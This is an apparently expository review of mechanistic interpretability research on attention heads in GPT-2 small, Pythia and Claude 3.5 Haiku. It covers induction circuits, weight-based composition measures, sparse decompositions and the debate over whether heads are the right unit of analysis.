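The entry in row a and column b is how much the score of a source position rises when the current token is a and the previous-token head has copied b to that position. A strong diagonal means that the score rises most when a and b are the same token, so the induction head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Apart from normalisation, the table is exact for this path, because a first-layer head in this model takes its values from token embeddings alone.

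The real first-layer head also attends a little to the current token and to the one two back, which blurs the match. Suppose it gives 0.7 of its attention to the previous token, 0.2 to the current one and 0.1 to the one two back, and that M, after the usual division, has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. When "green" appears again, the score is 7 at "lamp", 2 at each "green" and 1 at the token after "lamp". If 100 other tokens score 0, softmax still gives "lamp" about 90% of the attention.

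Softmax compares entries within a row of M, so a diagonal entry of 10 has no effect if the rest of its row is also 10. Adding a constant to a row leaves the attention unchanged but can make the eigenvalues more positive, so subtracting each row's mean before testing for a strong diagonal is safer.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test both halves of the mechanism, matching in M and copying in the induction head's output table. All the induction heads had extremely positive eigenvalues in both. The researchers had first noticed these heads for their large K-composition, but a large product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, so the test was not circular. The heads also passed a behavioural test on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics do not help. When a token has no earlier copy, an induction head attends to the first token and does nothing.

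Two common methods can miss what the previous-token head does here. When Elhage and colleagues froze all attention patterns and removed the paths through two heads in series, the loss barely changed. This rules out only V-composition, because freezing the patterns hides any effect on keys. They also warn about gradient methods, which give little credit to "green" when an induction head attends to "lamp" with near certainty, because a small change in the key then hardly changes the attention.

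### Previous-token heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the same pair of heads in GPT-2 small while studying indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, the first clause mentions Mary and then John, the second has John handing over a drink, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Their circuit contains 26 heads. S-inhibition heads (S for subject), near the end of the circuit, steer the name mover heads away from "John", so that the name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

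They introduced path patching to find which heads use which other heads' output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only a chosen input of chosen later heads, directly or through MLPs but not through other heads. They then ran the rest of the model and measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's. It averages 3.56 in the intact model.

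Patching the keys of the induction heads at the token after the first "John" identified L2H2 and L4H11. These two heads also attend to the previous token more than any others on sequences of random tokens, so the previous-token label does not depend on sentences about Mary and John. However, neither head is in layer 0, and L4H11 is in the fifth of twelve layers. The vector L4H11 copies may therefore contain much more than the previous token's embedding, so the table M is only an approximation.

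Induction can also work another way in models that add position embeddings to the residual stream. An early head can copy the position of the first "green" to the second, and a later head can use that position in its query to attend to the token after the first "green". Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the induction heads' queries at the second "John" and found no significant effect. On this task, at least, earlier heads seem to influence the induction heads mainly through their keys.

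### Token, position or "seen before"

GPT-2 small also detects that "John" is a repeat through duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier copy. Wang and colleagues identified L0H1 and L3H0 as clear cases and L0H10 as a less clear one that also attends to tokens in between. The S-inhibition heads use their values to read the outputs of L0H1, L3H0 and two induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9.

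A duplicate-token head could copy the name "John", write the position of the first "John", or only mark the second one as a repeat. Wang and colleagues separated the first two signals at the S-inhibition heads, a step later in the circuit, by replacing those heads' output with their output on altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the first clause inverts the position signal, because the first "John" now stands where "Mary" was. Using other names changes the token signal.

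| Token signal | Logit difference, original position signal | Logit difference, inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while inverting the token signal lowers it by about 2, so position matters more than the name. The position seems to be relative, because the logit difference stayed at 3.57 when the researchers took the output from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John".

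The researchers then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position signal in these heads did at least 88% as much damage as changing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its positions did less than 8% as much. So for this task, the part of these heads' output that matters is mostly about position. But the researchers patched both groups together, so the result doesn't show how much of the signal came from the duplicate-token heads. They also didn't check whether the W_OV of these heads copies position embeddings.

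For L0H1, the head equation suggests why position would matter. Kamoda and colleagues found that this head mostly attends to the current token, because it favours identical tokens. Suppose a copy at position j takes a share w of the attention from the current position i. Leaving out normalisation, the write is then

W_OV (e + p_i) + w W_OV (p_j − p_i)

Both tokens have the same embedding e, so the copy adds nothing about the token's identity. It adds a vector that is zero when there is no copy and otherwise depends on the two positions. This term can mark the token as a repeat and show where the first copy is. In a rotary model, a layer-0 head that attended only to copies of the current token would write the same vector whether or not there was an earlier copy. It would need a sink or some other source to signal repetition. L3H0 can use more than embeddings because it reads a stream that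 three layers have already written to.

Wang and colleagues' experiments could not isolate a plain "seen before" signal, because the second mention of the subject is a repeat in all six versions of the sentences. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) provides the best evidence for such a signal. They split the W_OV of L3H0 into its singular directions and found two that the S-inhibition heads read far more strongly than the rest. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

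They also added vectors from this two-dimensional space to the stream at one of the two names in the first clause, just before the S-inhibition heads. Depending on which name received the vector and on the vector's size, the name mover L9H9 shifted its attention from one name to the other. The added vector didn't depend on which names were in the sentence, so it can't have worked by copying a name. Random heads and other singular directions did not have this effect. The test doesn't rule out that a token's place within the space also reflects its distance from the earlier copy.

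The model's errors fit this account. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were repeated. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the increase.

### The composition score

These studies ran the model to find which heads communicate. Elhage and colleagues proposed measuring the potential for communication from weights alone. Let W_OV belong to the earlier head, and let R be the matrix with which the later head reads: its W_QK for keys, W_QKᵀ for queries or its own W_OV for values. The composition score is

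C = ‖R W_OV‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the earlier head writes only in directions that R maps to zero, the score is zero. For unrelated matrices in a 768-dimensional stream, the score is about 1/√768, or 0.036.

The first published diagram of these scores contained an error because a bug in Elhage and colleagues' software reordered the matrices in a way that changed the norm. The error happened to highlight induction. The corrected diagram still shows the link from the previous-token head to the induction heads, but it also shows more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

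In GPT-2 small, the score is too noisy to identify known links. Merullo and colleagues found that heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Singular value decomposition helps to explain why. If the earlier head's W_OV has output directions u_k with strengths s_k, then

C² = Σ_k s_k² c_k² / Σ_k s_k², where c_k = ‖R u_k‖ / ‖R‖

The squared score is an average over all 64 directions, weighted by their squared strengths. Suppose the strengths are equal, one direction has c_k = 0.5 and the other 63 are at the chance level of 0.036. The full score is then only 0.07, although the later head reads one direction 14 times as strongly as chance. If that direction instead has a small s_k, it adds almost nothing to the average.

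Merullo and colleagues therefore looked at each c_k separately, which is how they found the two directions in L3H0. In the S-inhibition head L8H6, one direction's score with the queries of L9H9 was five standard deviations above the average for the head's 64 directions. They found no such outlier between the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5, even though path patching links previous-token heads to induction heads.

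A possible explanation is that previous-token heads send more information than duplicate-token heads. One or two directions are enough to mark a token as a repeat. A head probably needs many directions to encode which of 50,257 tokens came before, and none of them has to stand out. A method for finding single strong directions would then work well for duplicate-token heads but poorly for previous-token heads.

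### The projection kernel

A measure that counts all directions equally should do better on broad links. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* proposes one that ignores singular values and compares only the spaces. For the link from a previous-token head to an induction head, it compares the space spanned by the columns of the earlier head's W_O with the space that the later head's W_K reads.

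The comparison uses principal angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on up to 64. The projection kernel is

PK = Σ_k cos² θ_k = ‖Uᵀ U′‖²

where the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two spaces. The kernel is 64 if the spaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For random spaces in GPT-2 small, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Kernels between trained heads are more spread out, even for pairs of weights that have no obvious reason to match, so the paper warns against using this distribution as a significance test.

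In a two-layer attention-only model, the kernel was large only between the top induction head and the two strongest previous-token heads. The composition score was large for only one of those pairs and was noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the 20 largest kernels for keys include links from previous-token heads such as L4H11 and L5H6 to induction heads. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but falls to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. The choice of measure therefore matters most for the links that a researcher would want to examine.

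The paper also tested whether the highest-scoring pairs tend to involve heads with a known function. In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads had one. The area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score, while a random ranking would give about 0.25. For links through values, two general measures of matrix similarity scored 0.41 and 0.43, higher than the kernel's 0.29. A pair counts as correct in this test if it contains known heads, even if the two heads don't communicate, so the results are only indirect evidence about links.

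A strong one-dimensional link can also be hard to see with the kernel, because its value rises only from 5.3 to about 6.2 when two otherwise random spaces share exactly one direction. Even the paper's top 30 links of each type include none from duplicate-token or induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

A large kernel also doesn't establish that a head matches tokens correctly. Multiplying an induction head's W_K on the left by an invertible 64-by-64 matrix leaves its read space, and so the kernel, unchanged. But unless W_Q changes to compensate, the multiplication changes W_QK and can destroy the diagonal of M, so that "green" matches "lamp" or nothing. The kernel can help in choosing which pairs of heads to examine, but finding out which tokens the later head matches still requires the table M.

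### Singular-vector signals on real prompts

Weights show which directions a head can read, but a given text may use only a few of them. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each attention score into contributions from the singular directions of the later head's W_QK:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k) σ_k (v_kᵀ x_j)

They add an extra row and column to include the biases. To separate signal from noise, they discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms are all positive and add up to roughly the whole score. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 possible terms remain, and often only two or three.

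L4H11 mostly used a single term when it attended to the previous token, as one might expect if it only needs to detect that two positions are adjacent. L3H0 used many, which makes sense for a head that checks whether two tokens are identical. These terms describe only how each head selects the token it attends to. L4H11 probably needs many more directions for what it writes.

To trace a link, Franco and Crovella take the write o_j that an earlier head added at the source token and compute

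contribution = Σ_k √σ_k (v_k·o_j)

over the remaining terms only. For a write at the current token, u_k replaces v_k. Tracing back from the name movers on 256 prompts recovered many of the links that Wang and colleagues had found, along with new ones. For example, L2H8 attends to the verb and feeds L4H11, so even a previous-token head may depend on other early heads.

They then removed each signal from the earlier head's output, either everywhere or only at the input of the later head. Almost every removal lowered the logit difference, and doubling the signal raised it. Edits at a single later head's input were tiny, generally leaving the residual stream with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original. Removing all the traced signals from both L0H9 and L0H11 everywhere had a large effect, larger than removing them from either head alone. The output of L0H9, one of Gibson's six context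 heads, therefore seems to matter for GPT-2's performance on at least this task.

The logit difference shows that a signal matters, but not that it matters by changing the later head's attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) builds the attention weight into a successor method, ACC++. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction of the later head. On the key side, this write is v_k (v_k·o). ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them in that order, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

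This gives smaller circuits than the previous version of the method, which used scores before the softmax. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the average number of links fell from 639 to 154. Most signals now use a single direction. Franco and colleagues also asked a language model to describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. By their test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted those texts better than random texts, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is easy to pass because even a vague description can do so.

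ACC++ also works for rotary models, where Merullo and colleagues could not calculate clean composition scores for queries and keys. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the stream vectors, so each head has one W_QK for all distances.

### Does overlap predict dependence?

Overlap between two heads' weights can indicate that the later head depends on the earlier one's output. Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of W_OV to zero in each S-inhibition head in turn and measured how much more L9H9 attended to the correct name than to the other name. Removing the direction with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although the effect was weak for L7H3. When they instead kept only the direction with the highest composition score in each S-inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. It fell to 0.04 when they kept only the strongest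 direction. The composition score, which reflects what the later head reads, was therefore a much better guide to which direction L9H9 uses than how strongly the earlier head writes it.

But overlap can also be irrelevant to a task. The strongest direction of L8H3 has a high composition score with L9H9, yet removing that direction changed the attention difference by less than 0.01. L8H3 seems to attend to plausible continuations of the text, so its connection to L9H9 may matter on other prompts. All of these tests were on heads in layers 7 and 8, where earlier work had already identified the circuit.

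In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this question across whole models, using methods from brain research. For every pair of heads in different layers, they added up the norms ‖R W_OV‖ for queries, keys and values, without dividing by the size of the matrices. They then correlated this total with how closely the lengths of the two heads' writes rise and fall together over ordinary text, after correcting for the length of the stream. The correlations were as follows.

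| Model | Whole model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.03 | not given | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | not given | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Overlap barely predicts shared activity across a whole model, but predicts it moderately well in the early layers of Pythia-160M. Grouping heads by activity alone was more informative. The resulting clusters partly matched the seven classes in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and matched them much better than clusters from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights did.

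The low correlations are weak evidence against a link between overlap and dependence, because shared activity is a poor measure of dependence. Li and colleagues compare two heads' activity at the same token, which would probably miss induction, because the previous-token head writes at "lamp" and the induction head uses that output at the second "green". A previous-token head may also write a vector of similar length at every position, so its activity would hardly vary even if the induction head depended on it completely. Two heads can also be active together because both read the same earlier output, even if neither depends on the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is correlational, and they did not ablate any heads.

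The most direct test is to remove what the early head writes and record the later head's attention. ACC++ calculates this effect for one attention weight at a time, holding the other inputs fixed. Wang and colleagues patched the previous-token heads and let later activations change in response, but they reported the effect on the logit difference, which is measured several layers later.

One could test whether L5H5's keys rely on L4H11's output by running GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens and replacing that output with its average for each position, only in L5H5's keys. If they do, L5H5 should attend less to the token after the earlier copy and more to the first token of the text, its default target. Replacing the output only in L5H5's queries or values should leave its attention pattern mostly intact. L2H2 and other heads also attend to the previous token, so a small effect from replacing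 L4H11's output alone would be weak evidence until the test included those heads too.

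## Heads with several functions, and functions spread over several heads

Several heads in GPT-2 small attend to the previous token, so removing any one of them may change little. By contrast, a polysemantic head performs several unrelated functions, and removing it disturbs all of them at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating such a head shows that it matters but not which function it serves.

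A shortage of heads is enough to produce this kind of sharing. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies small attention models that learn N regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task gets its own pair of heads. With more than two heads but fewer than 2N, some heads work on several tasks, and the model still performs almost as well as it would with dedicated pairs. A language model has far more to learn than it has heads, so one might expect its heads to be shared too.

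### Features of a whole attention layer

Researchers can look for features in the output of a whole attention layer and then work out which heads contribute to each feature. This avoids assuming that individual heads are the right units of analysis. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* applied this method to all twelve layers of GPT-2 small in 2024.

The autoencoder takes the mixtures of value vectors from a layer's twelve heads, joined end to end into a vector of 768 numbers. It rebuilds this vector from a few directions in a dictionary, which has 24,576 entries for most layers. Each direction d also has 768 entries, so it splits into twelve blocks, one per head. The paper uses the relative length of a block as that head's share of the feature:

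share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / Σ_m ‖d_m‖

If the blocks for two heads have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the shares are 57% and 43%.

These shares depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the value vector. Multiplying one head's W_V by 10 and dividing its W_O by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged, but the head's block becomes ten times as long once the dictionary is converted to match. Measuring the length of W_O d_k, which is what the block adds to the residual stream, would remove this dependence.

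The shares are the same for every text. To trace a feature on one particular text, the paper uses the fact that its activation, before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, is a sum over heads and source positions:

activation_i = Σ_k Σ_j A_ij^k w_k·(W_V^k x_j) + constant

Here w_k is head k's block of the feature's encoder vector, and x_j is the normalised stream vector. The largest terms show which tokens supplied the feature. The sum can't show why the heads attended to those tokens, because it takes the attention weights as given.

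The reconstructions vary in quality, even in the first four layers.

| Layer | Average number of active features | Loss recovered | Features with a clear meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% |

At 100% loss recovered, the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the real output, and at 0% it predicts as badly as with zeros. Replacing the output with zeros does a lot of damage, so these figures can look too good. When the researchers put the layer-0 reconstruction into the model, the logit difference on indirect object identification dropped noticeably despite the 99% loss recovered, while the reconstructions for layers 1 to 6 left it about the same. The last column is based on the researchers' own judgement of 30 features per layer, so the 97% for layer 0 has a confidence interval from 82% to almost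 100%.

### What the heads of GPT-2 small seem to do

For each of the 144 heads, the researchers examined the ten features in which that head had the largest share. In the first four layers, most features responded to single tokens or two-token sequences, and others to particular verbs, fragments of names or the wider context.

Six of the top ten features for L0H1 are variants of "of". Nine of the top ten for L0H5 concern repeated tokens, as do eight of the top ten for L3H0. Wang and colleagues had classed L0H1 as a duplicate-token head, which is compatible with the new label. A head that attends to copies of the current token writes something that depends mostly on that token, so its features could well stand for single tokens such as "of".

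*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, because only 14 heads had ten closely related features. In eight more heads, all but one or two of the ten features were closely related, and in another four the features fell into exactly two groups.

The estimate depends on what counts as one function. All ten features for L5H10 respond to context and raise the scores of related words. The researchers called the head polysemantic because the contexts were unrelated, but said one could also see it as a general context head. The same ambiguity applies to Gibson's six context heads. Their output distinguishes astronomy, program code and British spelling, but they compute all of it with one kind of weighted average.

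Ten features are also a small sample. If they are unrelated, the head probably has several functions, but even if they are alike, features further down the list may reveal others. The selection also favours features that come mostly from one head, so it tends to miss functions that several heads share.

The researchers checked one head, L10H2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it both copies digits and completes web addresses. On artificial prompts for each task, ablating L10H2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. L10H2 is a late head, but measuring the effect of ablation separately on texts that require each function also works for early heads.

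Features can also reveal a distinction that attention patterns don't show. Wang and colleagues' results suggested that GPT-2 small tracks the distance between two mentions of "John". Three layer 5 features, which come mainly from the induction head L5H5, suggested that it instead tracks whether the first "John" came before or after the "and" in a phrase such as "John and Mary". L5H5 attends in the usual induction pattern in both cases.

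To test this, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. Those prompts had different names, a different opening and extra words between the mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". On a scale from 0% (outputs zeroed) to 100% (intact model), the logit difference stayed at 93%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" lowered it to 43%. A similar feature appears in layer 3, so the duplicate-token head L3H0 may write some of this information too.

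### Combining several heads' attention

Two heads can perform a function together that neither performs alone. Suppose the first gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to tokens a and b, and the second gives them 0.25 and 0.75. Let W_OV contain 1.5 u vᵀ in the first head and −0.5 u vᵀ in the second. Their total write along u is then

1.5 (0.75 v·a + 0.25 v·b) − 0.5 (0.25 v·a + 0.75 v·b) = v·a

The pair copies from a alone, although both heads attend to both tokens. A researcher who looked only at the second head would think that it suppresses v. Removing that head would leave 1.125 v·a + 0.375 v·b, so the copying would continue but include some of b. Along other directions, the same two heads could have the factors −0.5 and 1.5, and so copy from b alone.

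Many researchers call this attention superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term for layers that perform more functions than they have heads.

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described a method that can represent such combinations, which they call a multi-token transcoder. It learns to predict a layer's output from features that move between positions:

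write_i = Σ_k d_k Σ_j (Σ_h ℓ_kh A_ij^h) f_k(x_j)

Here f_k(x_j) is how active feature k is at the source, and d_k is the direction it writes at the destination. The feature's attention pattern is a weighted sum of the heads' patterns, with weights ℓ_kh. In the example above, the weights would be 1.5 and −0.5.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, along with a version in which each feature could use only one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of its features moved information between seemingly unrelated tokens. It is a special case of the full method, so it should not do better, but they consider the size of the gap and the loss of interpretability a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition. They present all these results as preliminary.

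Jermyn and colleagues also trained a single autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with a similar total error. They see this as significant evidence that attention representations span layers. The result could also arise because information persists in the residual stream, so heads in both layers can read the same feature and use it for different purposes.

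He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for whole attention layers. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small units replace each layer's twelve heads, with 64 active at a time. Each unit writes along a single direction. For each unit, they found the smallest number of original heads that together supply 90% of it.

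| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | About a half |
| 2 | About a quarter |
| 3 | About an eighth |
| More than 3 | About an eighth |

The proportions show no clear trend with depth, so early layers don't seem to be an exception. (The paper's main text says that only about 25% of units span several heads, which matches the appendix only if one counts units that need three or more.)

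A unit can span several heads without any superposition. For example, one unit raises the score of "you" when the text repeats a phrase containing that word. Two induction heads, L5H0 and L5H7, contribute almost equally to it. If two heads write the same thing for the same reason, a method that predicts only their sum will merge them.

Heads with similar attention patterns on average can still do different parts of a task. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found second-layer heads in a small transformer with the same average attention pattern but quite different patterns on individual sequences. The heads' effects were also not additive, which the paper offers as preliminary evidence of superposition.

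### Three functions in one early head

The best-documented early head with several functions is in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues studied it as one of the heads that measure line width. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later re-examined it in *HeadVis*, using an interactive tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text, and found three functions.

| Function | Current token | Attended token |
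|---|---|---|
| Line width | Newline | Previous newline |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |
| Split years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |

These functions account for most of the examples examined. Because each starts from a different kind of current token, the functions should rarely compete for attention at the same position. But they share one W_OV, so any difference in what the head writes must come from the attended tokens.

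A polysemantic MLP neuron always writes along the same vector, so later layers need other neurons to tell which of its meanings applies. A head can write in many directions, so if its outputs for newlines, word pieces and the "1" of a year are different enough, later layers can tell them apart from this head alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, but they have not determined whether this head is.

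To check the three functions, Luger and colleagues took the pairs of current and attended tokens for which the head's output was largest. They ran PCA separately on the queries, the keys, and the outputs scaled by attention weight. The three functions formed separate clusters in each analysis. They had assigned each pair to a function by fixed rules about tokens, without using the PCA.

They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but treat PCA as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. Clusters can differ along directions that vary a lot but don't affect the attention score, and a real difference may appear only in dimensions the plot leaves out. The three plots are also not independent, because the keys and outputs both come from the same vectors at the attended tokens. Newlines, digits and word pieces probably have quite different embeddings, so the random-matrix control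 described earlier would be useful.

The function for years has an unexplained limit. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Their earlier breakdown of the attention scores on individual examples had suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. The tokenizer splits each of these years in two, and the breakdown showed a feature for "1" interacting with a feature for the three digits that follow. The attention patterns had not revealed the limit either. When a function has few possible inputs, trying all of them is therefore safer than generalising from examples.

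By contrast, the queries, keys and outputs of a deeper head that helps to answer multiple-choice questions each formed one continuous cloud. In the residual stream, its feature for "correct answer" is almost at right angles to other features that mark relevant content, but the head's key weights map them close together. The same analysis of the line-width head's feature for years found only other features about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the multiple-choice head has one general function, identifying what the text is about to mention again. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the function precisely enough to test it.

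### Splitting weights into rank-one pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues split up a model's weights rather than its activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + remainder

Each subcomponent reads along v_c and writes along u_c. Unlike the singular directions that Ahmad and colleagues used to separate roles within a head, these directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank. A layer's subcomponents cover the weights of all its heads together, so one subcomponent can belong to several heads.

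The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of dimension 128. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 attention and MLP matrices. Training left about 10,000 in use, of which about 205 matter at any one position.

To decide which subcomponents matter, they train a second network to give each one a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each position. Then multiplying a subcomponent by any number between g and 1 should not change the model's output much. A subcomponent can therefore be shrunk or removed if its g is 0, but must stay as it is if its g is 1.

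This must hold for every combination of unimportant subcomponents, not just when all of them are removed together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an attention score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so both are important. There are too many combinations to check, so the method tries random ones and also uses adversarial ablation, which searches for the multipliers that damage the output most. Training penalises the damage, the number of important subcomponents and how often each one is important.

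The result is only partly faithful to the model. Keeping only the subcomponents with non-zero importance raises the cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Under adversarial ablation, the KL divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25 after 160, so a longer search can find damaging combinations of subcomponents that the method labels unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches would not necessarily be desirable.

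### Previous-token attention across heads

The decomposition also splits attention scores. Leaving out the usual scaling, the score in head h for a source τ positions back is

score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c·x_i) (u_c^hᵀ R_τ u_c′^h) (v_c′·x_j)

Here c runs over the query subcomponents and c′ over the key subcomponents. The vector u_c^h is the part of u_c that belongs to head h, and R_τ is the rotation from the position embedding. The reading directions v_c and v_c′ are the same for every head, and only the middle factor depends on the head and the distance.

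In layer 1, query subcomponent 316 is causally important on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%. If their activations are also fairly steady, what the pair adds to the attention score depends mostly on the distance between tokens. Suppose their vectors for one head lie in a single plane and the pair's contribution varies with distance τ as cos(τ − 1). This factor is 0.54 for the current token, 1 for the previous one and −0.42 for the token three back. It rises to 0.96 at a distance of seven, so a head needs several planes that rotate at different speeds to favour only recent tokens.

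The two subcomponents have their largest weights in L1H1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but they also have substantial weights in other heads. Across most of the layer, their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that ablating query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query subcomponents had very little effect. They then subtracted only what the pair of 316 and 329 adds to the attention scores on individual prompts, and the heads that had given recent tokens strong or moderate attention stopped doing so.

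The second test is more specific because query subcomponent 316 has another function. It directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, together with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words. L1H4 can attend to boundaries far back, while L1H2 attends only to very recent ones.

A third function is less widely spread. Query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with key subcomponents for "it" and "there", mainly in L1H3 and less in L1H5. The matching is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

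The ablations show that one query subcomponent affects attention in several heads, but this doesn't prove that the heads work together. Two heads with separate functions might both need the same nearly constant input. A single subcomponent could supply it to both, and the training penalties would favour this over two subcomponents that are always active. Ablating that subcomponent would change both heads even if no later layer combined their outputs. The tests also measured attention rather than the model's predictions.

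The subspace comparison mentioned earlier bears on whether the heads carry the same information. It covered all the layer-1 heads except L1H4, which seems uninvolved. The subspaces these heads read from were about as similar to one another as those of random matrices, and so were the subspaces they write to. The exception was L1H1 and L1H2, whose W_OV matrices were more similar than expected by chance.

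Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, on evidence they describe as weak, that the heads may divide up the previous token's vector to move more information than one head could. Each head can read at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so five heads with no overlap could read 640. One could test the idea by removing one head's write at a time and checking whether later positions lose different information about the previous token each time.

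### Whether to keep heads as units

The proposed replacements for heads differ in how much they explain.

| Unit | Attention pattern | Directions it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Head in GPT-2 small | Its own | Up to 64 |
| Attention-output autoencoder feature | Whatever the heads did on that text | 1 |
| Multi-token transcoder feature | A fixed mix of the heads' patterns | 1 |
| Unit in He and colleagues' replacement layer | Newly trained, with weights shared by a group of units | 1 |
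| Subcomponent of the output weights | The heads' own, with scores split into query-key pairs | 1 |

One reason to keep heads as units of analysis is that their attention weights and W_OV matrices are exact. Most alternatives approximate the layer and may leave out important information, as with the layer-0 autoencoder on indirect object identification. But an exact description of a head can still mix several functions. Subcomponents of the weights partly avoid this trade-off because, together with the remainder, they add up exactly to the model's matrices. Errors arise only when researchers leave some of them out.

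A head's functions also affect each other because they compete for attention. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the previous token and 0.3 to the last comma, removing the function that attends to commas raises the previous token's weight to 0.86. Because the functions' scores add but their attention weights don't, calculating one function's exact contribution requires accounting for the other. This matters more for a head like L1H1, where both functions can act at the same position, than for the line-width head, whose functions start from different tokens.

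Another objection to the replacements is that they all write along one direction at a time, so a head that copies whatever it attends to splits into many units. He and colleagues found separate units for induction on "you", on last names and on abbreviations. Luger and colleagues think copying might be better understood as a single function. One possible reply is to group the units afterwards, since Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features cluster by which heads they use. However, the sizes of such clusters varied smoothly, with no clear division between functions that need one direction and those that need many.

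People who want to replace heads as the unit of analysis can point to the line-width head, whose label was correct but incomplete because researchers first studied it on one task. They can also point to functions that span several heads, but that evidence is harder to judge. Jermyn and colleagues became more confident in 2025 that attention superposition exists, because their transcoders worked better when features could combine heads. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of it in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head and becomes clear only when several are studied together. Haiku's character-counting heads don't qualify, because each is interpretable on its own. Previous-token attention in Bushnaq and colleagues' model doesn't clearly qualify either, since L1H1 is recognisable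 as a previous-token head without the others.

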